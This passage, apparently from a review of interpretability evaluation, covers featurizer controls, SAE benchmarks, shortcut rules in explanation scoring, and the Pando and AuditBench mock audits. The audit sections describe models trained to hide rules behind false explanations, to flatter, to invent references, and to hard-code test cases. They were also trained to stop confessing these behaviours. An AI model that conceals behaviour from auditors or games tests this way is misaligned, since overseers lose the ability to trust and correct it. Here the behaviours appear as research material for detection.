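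Exaggerated effects matter most in benchmarks that rank methods by effect size, such as CausalGym, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. MIB counts answers, so exaggerating an effect further doesn't raise the score once the answer has changed. But a direction with an exaggerated effect can still change answers that the model's own activation wouldn't.

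As a control, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. MIB and RAVEL already include this baseline, but its accuracy on cities isn't a suitable reference, because patching the whole activation also changes attributes that should stay the same. A fair comparison would use only the prompts that ask for the patched attribute and compare logit differences. Tanyel and Ayvaz's library OwnEffect computes the values for their check.

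### Featurizers that could find anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that a featurizer can be too flexible. DAS can only rotate an activation. The paper proves that if any invertible function is allowed, a perfect match exists between practically any algorithm and any network that solves the task, so a perfect IIA would show nothing about how the network works. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different activation and that some activation exists for every possible output. Roughly speaking, the featurizer can then recover the input from the activation, compute the variable itself and produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

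They tested this on indirect-object sentences with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear featurizer reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer featurizer was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear featurizer rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy on the task.

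A finding about which layers hold a concept can also disappear when the featurizer is more flexible. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear featurizers found the variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear featurizers did almost equally well in all three layers.

The theorem does not establish whether a featurizer can learn such a match from limited data and apply it to new inputs. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and the non-linear featurizer had low accuracy on the test names, apparently because it had memorised the training names. Another safeguard is to restrict the featurizer to linear functions, but this assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly. Even linear featurizers sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task.

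Several controls follow from this debate, some of them borrowed from earlier work on probes, the classifiers that researchers train to read information from activations:

- Test on names, cities or objects that don't occur in the training data. RAVEL's split by entity does this, and multi-task DAS scored 5.5 points lower there than on new templates.
- Train the same featurizer on a task with arbitrary answers, to measure how much it can memorise.
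- Report accuracy for featurizers of several sizes, so that readers can see how much complexity a result needs.
- Train the featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights.

The last of these would be a useful test of the competition's non-linear methods. A randomly initialised Llama contains no information about cities, so any accuracy above that of a patch with no effect would have to come from the featurizer.

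## How are sparse autoencoders and written explanations of their features tested?

In MIB, researchers name a variable and then look for it. SAE features did worse at this, on average, than the plain dimensions of an activation. But people mostly use SAEs to find concepts that nobody has named in advance, so other benchmarks test an SAE's whole dictionary of features. They check whether the features match meaningful concepts, and whether a short written explanation of a feature predicts when it is active.

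### Training an SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *a* into a list *f* of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation *â*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe the usual form:

*f* = σ(*E*(*a* − *q*) + *p*)

*â* = *Df* + *q*

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constant vectors *p* and *q*. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero, so most features are inactive on any one token. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results.

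The original type of SAE minimises this loss, where λ sets how heavily active features count:

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

Newer SAEs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps the *k* strongest features on each token, BatchTopK keeps *k* per token on average, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, for example with its first 128 features and then its first 512, which pushes general concepts into the early features.

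A low reconstruction error shows that the features together hold most of the information in the activation, but each feature may still mix several concepts. Suppose one concept has the direction (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and both are present, so the activation is (1, 1). Two separate features with strength 1 reconstruct it perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41 also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the mixed feature if the two concepts nearly always occur together.

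### Public collections

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that training one SAE for Gemma-2 2B on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU. With public collections of SAEs, researchers can skip this training and test the same features that earlier work used. Zhang and Wang (2026) released one of the newest collections with *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

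| Collection | Models | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million features, depending on the layer |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1 8B | SAEs with 32,768 or 131,072 features |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 | Newer SAEs, including Matryoshka ones |
| Zhang and Wang's collection (2026) | Three language models | SAEs of several types, trained with many different settings |
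| Chanin's collection (2026) | Gemma-2 2B, one layer | 16 BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each saved at up to 28 points in training |

Each SAE is a set of weights for one location in one model. Small differences in how a researcher runs the model can make the features meaningless. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed feature strengths for GPT-2 small and compared them with values stored on the website Neuronpedia. The median correlation was 0.978 with the start-of-text marker and 0.082 without it.

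Researchers can also use these collections to patch features. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to transfer the strengths of 6 or 12 features between sentences that call for "is" and "are". They then recalculated the strengths with another method that reconstructed the activations at least as well. In 175 of 304 tests in Llama, the original patch made the other sentence's answer win. The alternative patch, rescaled to the same overall size, failed in 11 of those 175 cases and succeeded in one where the original had failed. A patching result can therefore depend on how the researcher computes the features' strengths, even with the same dictionary.

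### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, is the usual test suite for SAEs. Zhang and Wang count eight measures in it, which cover reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and the separation of concepts. Chanin describes the six that aim at overall quality:

| Test | Input | Intervention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Texts from five datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a text is in French | None | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the few most informative features |
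| sae-probes | The same kind of task, from 113 datasets | None | The same, with more careful training of the classifier |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Texts labelled for two attributes, such as profession and gender | Set the features most associated with the unwanted attribute to zero | How much of the bias in a classifier this removes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Texts from several related classes, such as four professions | Set the features that matter most for one class to zero | Damage to that class's classifier minus the average damage to the others |
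| RAVEL | Prompts about entities such as cities | Change the features linked to one attribute | Average of the Cause and Iso scores |
| Automated interpretation | Texts on which 1,000 randomly chosen features are active or inactive | None | How well a language model predicts a feature's activity from a written explanation |

For SCR, a researcher might train a classifier to recognise doctors from biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the classifier can succeed by detecting gender. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on balanced data, where a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%. If setting the ten features most associated with gender to zero raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 69%, the score is (69 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.3.

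TPP tests whether features are specific to one class. If setting ten features to zero lowers the accuracy of the classifier for nurses by 20 percentage points and lowers the accuracy of the classifiers for three other professions by an average of 5 points, the score is 0.15.

SAEBench also tests for particular faults. One is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on certain words because a more specific feature activates on them instead.

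*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is a lighter alternative to SAEBench that doesn't need a language model as a judge. It uses pairs of contrasting stories, much like the paired prompts used for patching. A feature for the contrasted concept should respond differently to the two stories. The paper reports a rank correlation of over 0.70 with SAEBench's results, and the dataset and code are public. The correlation makes CE-Bench a plausible substitute for SAEBench, but it can't show that either benchmark measures the right thing.

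### Artificial activations with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of Gemma or Llama. SynthSAEBench, from February 2026, avoids the problem by replacing the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 known directions. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, similar to "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". The program makes each activation in four steps:

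1. It decides at random which features are active. The most common ones have a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to be active together.
2. It switches off every feature whose parent in the tree is inactive, and keeps at most one of several competing children.
3. It draws a strength *c* for each active feature, which is higher on average when the parent is stronger.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction *d* by its strength, and adds the results and a constant vector *b*:

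*a* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

About 34 features are active at a time. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the 16,384 directions have to overlap. Researchers suspect that real models have this kind of overlap, called superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the amount of overlap is similar to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2 2B.

After training an SAE on these activations, a researcher can compare its learned features with the true ones in two ways. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the researcher pairs each learned direction with a different true one, choosing the pairs for the best total match, and averages their absolute cosine similarities. A perfect match scores 1. The F1 score combines precision and recall to measure how well each learned feature's activations coincide with those of the true feature closest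 to it.

#### What it reproduces

The results match several patterns seen in real language models. Matryoshka SAEs have the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform almost equally well. Allowing more active features raises recall but lowers precision.

SAE features are also worse detectors than ordinary classifiers, as they are on language models. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.974. The classifiers had an advantage because their thresholds were tuned separately for each feature, whereas the test counts an SAE feature as active whenever its strength is above zero.

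These matches suggest that the artificial data share some of the difficulties of real activations. But they concern broad patterns that researchers already knew about. A new finding from SynthSAEBench that was later confirmed in a language model would be stronger evidence.

#### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five types tested on the benchmark, but poor MCC and F1 scores. This type of SAE picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

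To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. Fewer dimensions make the true directions overlap more. Reconstruction got worse for every other type of SAE, as expected, but improved for Matching Pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell. On a language model, a researcher would have seen the better reconstruction but not the drop in MCC and F1, which can't be computed without knowing the true features. They conclude that Matching Pursuit's more flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations without learning the true features.

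Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, much as Lindner and colleagues do for Tracr. SAEs are built on the assumption that concepts are straight directions. The benchmark makes this true by design, so a method that passes may still fail on concepts with a more complicated shape. The recommended SAEs also have only 4,096 features, so they can't represent all 16,384 in the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for language models are probably too small as well, and that a good method should learn clean features anyway.

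### Does SAEBench give reliable scores?

Chanin, who helped develop both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, tested the repeatability of SAEBench's six quality measures by running each one five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93*s* for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging three runs per SAE reduces this to 2.3*s* by his formula, although his paper gives 1.6*s*.

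To compare the measures with ground truth, he trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and MCC. RAVEL and automated interpretation need real text, so he couldn't test them this way. He also trained four SAEs on Gemma-2 2B and ran SAEBench at many points during training.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC | Change during training |
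|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 | – | Rises |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.49 to 0.87 (with 16 features) | Rises |
| RAVEL, average of Cause and Iso | 0.706 | 0.004 | – | Rises |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | – | Rises |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | Falls for 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls for all 4 |
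| TPP, 10 features | 0.025 | About 0.04 | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | Falls for all 4 |

SCR and TPP clearly do worst, and Chanin recommends against using either. With TPP's standard setting of ten features, the smallest reliable difference between scores is larger than the score itself. SCR with ten features correlates well with MCC, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When SCR removes 500 features, better SAEs tend to score lower.

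Chanin also reports weaker evidence from variants of the artificial data, where SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. The training test is also limited, because it assumes that an SAE's features keep improving as training continues, which nobody can check directly on Gemma. The ground-truth test supports the conclusion for SCR with 500 features, but the two tests disagree for TPP with 500 features, whose score falls during training but correlates at 0.60 with MCC. The correlation is higher, at 0.71, in a control test on features that the SAE was not expected to learn, so it is hard to say what TPP measures.

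Sparse probing passes, with some reservations. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE detected single true features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With that many features, the test is too easy to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

RAVEL's score, the average of its Cause and Iso scores, varies much less between runs than either component. The average had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with nearly 0.02 for each component, so when one rises, the other must fall by almost as much. A researcher who cares mainly about changing the target attribute (Cause) or mainly about side effects (Iso) therefore needs several runs.

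#### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most research on SAEs compares small variations of one design. To see whether SAEBench can rank such variations, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores differed reliably between versions. These were two sae-probes scores, the RAVEL average, and four basic statistics such as reconstruction error.

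For nine of the 34 scores, every seed produced a different winner, which is fewer than the 13 or so expected if all the scores were pure noise. The lack of agreement between measures is more informative. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 on the four very different SAEs from the training test, and 0.08 on the four similar ones.

Reconstruction error distinguishes SAEs more consistently than any quality measure does, but in SynthSAEBench, the SAEs with the best reconstruction had some of the worst features.

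#### Damaged SAEs

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature kept its activity but added the wrong vector to the model's activations. Average sparse probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes and automated interpretation scores stayed at 0.881 and 0.790, because these tests use only the encoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero.

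The result matters for activation patching because the decoder determines the vector that a feature patch writes into the residual stream. Of the measures Chanin recommends for judging features, only RAVEL would detect a faulty decoder, and SAEBench's version of it works only on Gemma-2 2B. Researchers patching features in another model would need a separate test of those features' effects.

An SAE with random weights scored below the trained SAE on all six tests but still reached 0.744 on sparse probing, so a score of that size means little without a baseline. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automated interpretation and causal editing. The comparison may depend on how researchers construct the random features.

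### Scoring a written explanation

People who use SAEs usually read a short explanation of each feature, such as "days of the week". Because each SAE has tens of thousands of features, researchers have a language model write the explanations, based on texts on which each feature is strongly active. A second model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity on new texts. Accurate predictions presumably mean that the explanation is good.

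There are three common versions of the test. In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the second model predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In *detection*, it only answers whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, the text has some tokens marked, and the model answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Researchers can score the yes-or-no answers by balanced accuracy:

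balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

A model that always says yes scores 0.5.

The choice of test texts can make the score meaningless for rare features. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 tokens, it has a 90% chance of never being active. An explanation that mentions only Socrates would then pass, as would almost any other.

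Averaging over features can also hide problems with the few that produce a disproportionate share of the activity. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features contributed a median of 7.8% of the total feature strength on an input. SAEBench draws 1,000 features at random, so a test of an SAE with 65,000 features has about an 86% chance of missing all ten. Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest shares are less interpretable than others and more often duplicate one another. They therefore propose DAME, a measure that accounts for each feature's share.

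### Scores without explanations

In October 2026, Chen showed that a simple rule can do very well on fuzzing tests without using the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 small use 17-token excerpts, cut so that the feature's strongest activation falls on the ninth token, as it did in 91.3% of the active examples for 500 random features. The pipeline marks the most active tokens in active examples, which nearly always include the ninth, but marks other positions in inactive examples. The rule "say yes if the ninth token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

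Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code. If the marks in inactive examples were spread at random, the rule would score 0.880, much closer to the models' scores. Another rule, which uses only the number of marked tokens and not their positions, scored 0.969.

Other public test sets contain different clues:

| Test set | Rule that ignores the explanation | Score of the rule | Score of a model that reads it |
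|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | The ninth token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2 2B | The number of marks differs from that in inactive examples | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, software for automated interpretation | One particular position is unmarked | 0.978 | – |
| OpenAI's simulation data for neurons in GPT-2 XL | The text is among the first five | 0.227 (correlation) | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

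The last rule works because OpenAI's files list the five texts with the strongest activations first. GPT-4 wasn't given that order, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so rules about marks don't apply there.

#### Did the models use the clues?

Chen found little sign of it. Three models each saw 11 active examples in which the ninth token was unmarked. The rule would have rejected all 11, but each model accepted 9 or 10. The sample is small, and the models may have made some use of the count, since their accuracy was somewhat higher where the rule that counts marks was more accurate.

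Chen also compared tests with and without the position clue. To remove the clue, he cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. For this comparison he used Jev, a commercial system that chooses among given answers. Its average simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones, but the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.732. The sets also differed in length and in their mix of examples, so the missing clue may explain only part of the fall. By the criteria Chen had fixed beforehand, the experiment didn't show that the clue changes which features come out as well explained, but with 49 features from one SAE, it couldn't rule this out.

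The danger is greater for a model trained on such data, because it can learn the clue. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's excerpts scored 0.526 on new features, but a version trained without explanations still scored 0.438. The first model's score fell to 0.193 on the new excerpts.

#### Removing the clues

Cutting excerpts at random points removes the position clue. On Chen's new excerpts, a rule that always picks the same position scored at most 0.015. For fuzzing, he proposes giving inactive examples the same pattern of marks as active ones. No rule based only on the marks could then score above 0.5 on average. He proved this limit but hasn't built such a test set.

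An easy control is to give the model another feature's explanation. On the new excerpts, this lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models do use the explanations. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, which would also let readers judge older results.

### FIND

FIND, an earlier benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, tests explanations against known answers. It contains functions on numbers and text that resemble possible parts of a neural network, each with a correct description. The system being tested can't see a function's code. It chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes its own description, which the benchmark compares with the correct one. Like Tracr's compiled programs, these functions are simpler and tidier than the components of a trained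 language model.

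## Do the methods reveal behaviour that a model does not explain itself?

An accurate explanation of a feature may not help anyone predict how a model will behave. Researchers therefore also test methods in mock audits, in which an investigator tries to discover a behaviour that someone has trained into a model. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

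A mock audit needs a baseline in which the investigator only talks to the model. To use an SAE, for example, an investigator has to run the model on some prompts and usually sees the answers. If one answer is "I always take the user's side", the investigator can report the behaviour without looking at any features. Without the baseline, the SAE would still get the credit. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

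### Pando's 720 hidden rules

Pando, released in April, controls what a model reveals about itself. It consists of 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 2B that each answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Every input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. The fields describe a car to buy, a film to watch or a request that may violate a safety policy.

Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree that checks between one and four of the fields. In one illustration from the policy scenario, the model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each scenario, number of fields and type of explanation:

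- **No explanation:** the training data contain only answers.
- **Truthful explanation:** each answer comes with a reason that names the fields in the rule.
- **False explanation:** the answers follow the rule, but the reasons come from a second tree that uses entirely different fields. The policy model might cite an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.

They kept only models that answered more than 95% of validation cases correctly. They know exactly which fields determine the answer, but not which components compute it, which they would know for a compiled model.

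### One model, from rule to prediction

One of the car models follows the simplest kind of rule. It answers yes if the car is used and no if it is new, and its training included no explanations. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about 100 cars, and the investigator sees ten of them with the answers. One is a used white BMW from 2016 with 450 horsepower and a price of $37,259. The answer is yes.
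2. An interpretability method analyses the model on the same ten inputs. For the BMW, relevance patching gives the car's condition a score of 7.85, its price 6.82, its year 4.80 and its colour 0.91.
3. GPT-5.1 reads the ten answers and the method's output, and writes down a rule, ideally "yes if used".
4. GPT-4.1 applies the written rule to the other 90 cars without seeing the model's answers.

Held-out accuracy is the share of those 90 predictions that match the model's answers. The right rule would score almost 100%, while a rule based on an irrelevant field, such as colour, would score about 50%.

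Other methods gave less useful output for the BMW. When the investigator started the model's reply with "yes, because", the model added nothing. The logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers, showed "yes" among the top words from the middle layers onwards but didn't show why. The highest-scoring SAE features in the first layer included one for programming concepts.

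Rules with more fields are much harder to recover. A tree with four fields has 16 end points, so ten examples can't reach them all.

### How much internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the benefit of any method that looks inside the model. They compare the best possible predictor that has the ten answers and any explanation from the model with one that also has the method's output. The gain in accuracy can't exceed

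√(*I* / 2)

where *I* is the information that the output adds about the model's next answer, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the method adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully, the method adds no information and can't improve accuracy at all.

The limit applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A method that adds no information could still improve its predictions by pointing to a pattern in the ten answers, or worsen them by adding distracting text.

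### Results with true, false and missing explanations

The table shows held-out accuracy in percent, averaged over 240 models per column. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points.

| What the investigator has besides the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
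| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features, selected by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a search over decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model works best when it explains itself truthfully. When explanations are missing or false, the two gradient-based methods improve accuracy by about 3 to 5 points over using the ten answers alone. None of the other methods gives a reliable gain.

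The last row weakens the case for internal access. The search generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers and takes a vote among the rest. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it does about as well as ordinary gradients. Relevance patching beats it by 2.6 points without explanations, but by only 0.2 points with false ones. The search has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree. But its results show that GPT-5.1 could have inferred more from the ten answers, so part of the apparent gain from gradients may come from helping GPT-5.1 use those answers.

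There is better evidence that gradients help the investigator name the right fields. Without explanations, the F1 score for the fields was 78.4% with relevance patching, 73.6% with ordinary gradients, 68.0% for the tree search and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 given only the ten answers. Relevance patching therefore seems to add information about which fields matter. Much of that advantage disappears in the accuracy score, because the investigator also needs the right thresholds and answer at each end point. With four fields, every method based on GPT-5.1 had an accuracy between 56% and 61%.

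Internal access helps most when examples are scarce. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points when explanations were missing or false. Pando also uses randomly chosen inputs. An auditor who could choose them could find many of the relevant fields without access to the activations, by changing one field at a time and checking whether the answer changes. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that fixed queries don't reflect real audits and propose letting the auditor choose the queries.

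### Relevance patching

Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching, or RelP, in 2025 as a variant of attribution patching. RelP still starts from *δ*, the change in an activation, but multiplies it by a coefficient from a modified backward pass instead of a gradient:

estimated effect = *δ* · *ρ*

The coefficient *ρ* comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The modified pass changes how the calculation goes back through the nonlinear parts of a transformer:

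- **Activation functions.** Suppose a function turns an input of 2 into 1 and is almost flat there, with a slope of 0.1. An ordinary gradient would multiply by 0.1, which makes the input look unimportant. RelP multiplies by the output divided by the input, 1/2 = 0.5.
- **Products.** If a component multiplies 3 by 4, each factor times its gradient gives 12, so the two contributions add up to 24, twice the actual output. RelP halves each one, which gives 6 + 6 = 12.
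- **Attention weights and layer normalisation.** RelP treats the weights and the scaling factor as constants, so it ignores how a change in the input would alter them.

These rules don't require any extra passes. They make RelP less sensitive to the slope at one particular point, but it remains an estimate.

Pando has no counterfactual prompts, so there is no *δ* to multiply by. Zhong and colleagues score each token by the length of the vector that RelP's modified backward pass assigns to it, then add up the scores in each field. Their results therefore test the backward pass but not RelP's estimates of a patch's effect. None of the 18 variants they compared uses exact activation patching.

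### Why the other methods failed

Zhong and colleagues suspected that most methods detect what the input is about and not how the model decides. To check, they collected each method's scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They then measured how much of the variation depended on which field it was, and how much more they could explain by also knowing whether the field belonged to the model's rule:

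| Method | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by activity and rarity | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, selected by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens scored the word for one field higher than the word for another in nearly every model, whatever the rule. Many SAE features likewise responded to the BMW brand or to cars in general. These features were active because the prompt mentioned a car, so the investigator could not use them to tell which details affected the answer.

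The SAE analysis counts a feature towards a field only if the feature's written explanation mentions that field, so both the analysis and GPT-5.1 would miss a feature that tracked the decision but had the wrong explanation. Circuit tracing, which follows the effects of learned features from the input to the answer, produced so much output that Zhong and colleagues had to filter it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens. They call for work on better ways of presenting such output. Because of this filtering, Pando's result applies to circuit tracing in this form and doesn't rule out that the output contained the relevant information.

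The coding agent Claude Code also tried to improve the investigator, testing 78 versions in about 25 hours. The best version scored 82.7% on car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone, but none found a new kind of useful signal.

### AuditBench: 14 behaviours in a larger model

Unlike a real auditor, Pando's investigator knows that there is a rule and which ten fields it might use. Anthropic had earlier trained a single model with a hidden objective for investigators to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), first released in February, extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

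Each version has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts: one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, one invents references about AI safety, and one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another responds to impossible coding problems with code that only hard-codes the test cases, and presents it as a solution.

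#### Training and concealment

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. Half of the versions learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about researchers observing the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. During the audit, the system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4 but doesn't mention the behaviour.

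Many models then described their behaviour when asked, which Sheshadri and colleagues call confessing. To prevent this, they used an automated interrogator to extract confessions and another model to rewrite the answers without them. They then trained the models with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate the rewritten answers, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. KTO reduced confessions more. With two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of concealing it, the 14 behaviours give 56 models.

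#### The audit

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and write system prompts, and in most runs it has one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times on each of the 56 models in each of 13 set-ups.

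Several tools prompt the model in unusual ways without using its activations. *Prefilling* starts the model's reply for it. *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message, and *text completion* has it continue a text outside any conversation. In the *scaffolded* versions, another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the responses.

The tools that use activations are SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering and activation oracles. Steering adds a vector to the activations, either to make the model more honest or to imitate the effect of prefilling. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations.

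| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The value of internal access depended on the training. The next table shows how much success rates changed, on average, when the agent had one of the five tools that use activations:

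| Behaviour learned from | Concealed with SFT | Concealed with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | About +1 point | −3.8 points |

Internal access helped on the first type of model, but the scaffolded tools did better. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce those documents. On models that had learned from conversations and were trained with KTO to conceal the behaviour, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points, so testing only the first type would overstate how much internal access helps.

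The comparison favours the scaffolded tools because they can collect up to 100 new responses per call, while the SAE tool returns the same features from 50 fixed prompts every time. Tool output doesn't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens, so part of the advantage may come from asking the model more questions. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting the number of questions. Giving every tool the same number of responses from the model would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra questions. Testing the agent with ten guesses and no access to the model would also help, since some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are common chatbot faults that it might guess.

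#### Evidence that the agent didn't use

A tool can find the right evidence without improving the agent's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In the model that memorises test cases, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted effort investigating.

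Activations clearly helped in some cases. For one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which concerned regulation and AI governance. However, scaffolded prefilling succeeded in 15 runs. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, no tool that uses activations helped, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

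Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data, the code that generates the data, the agent and the evaluation software. They also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, which need much less computing power than a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Do the models show the behaviours?

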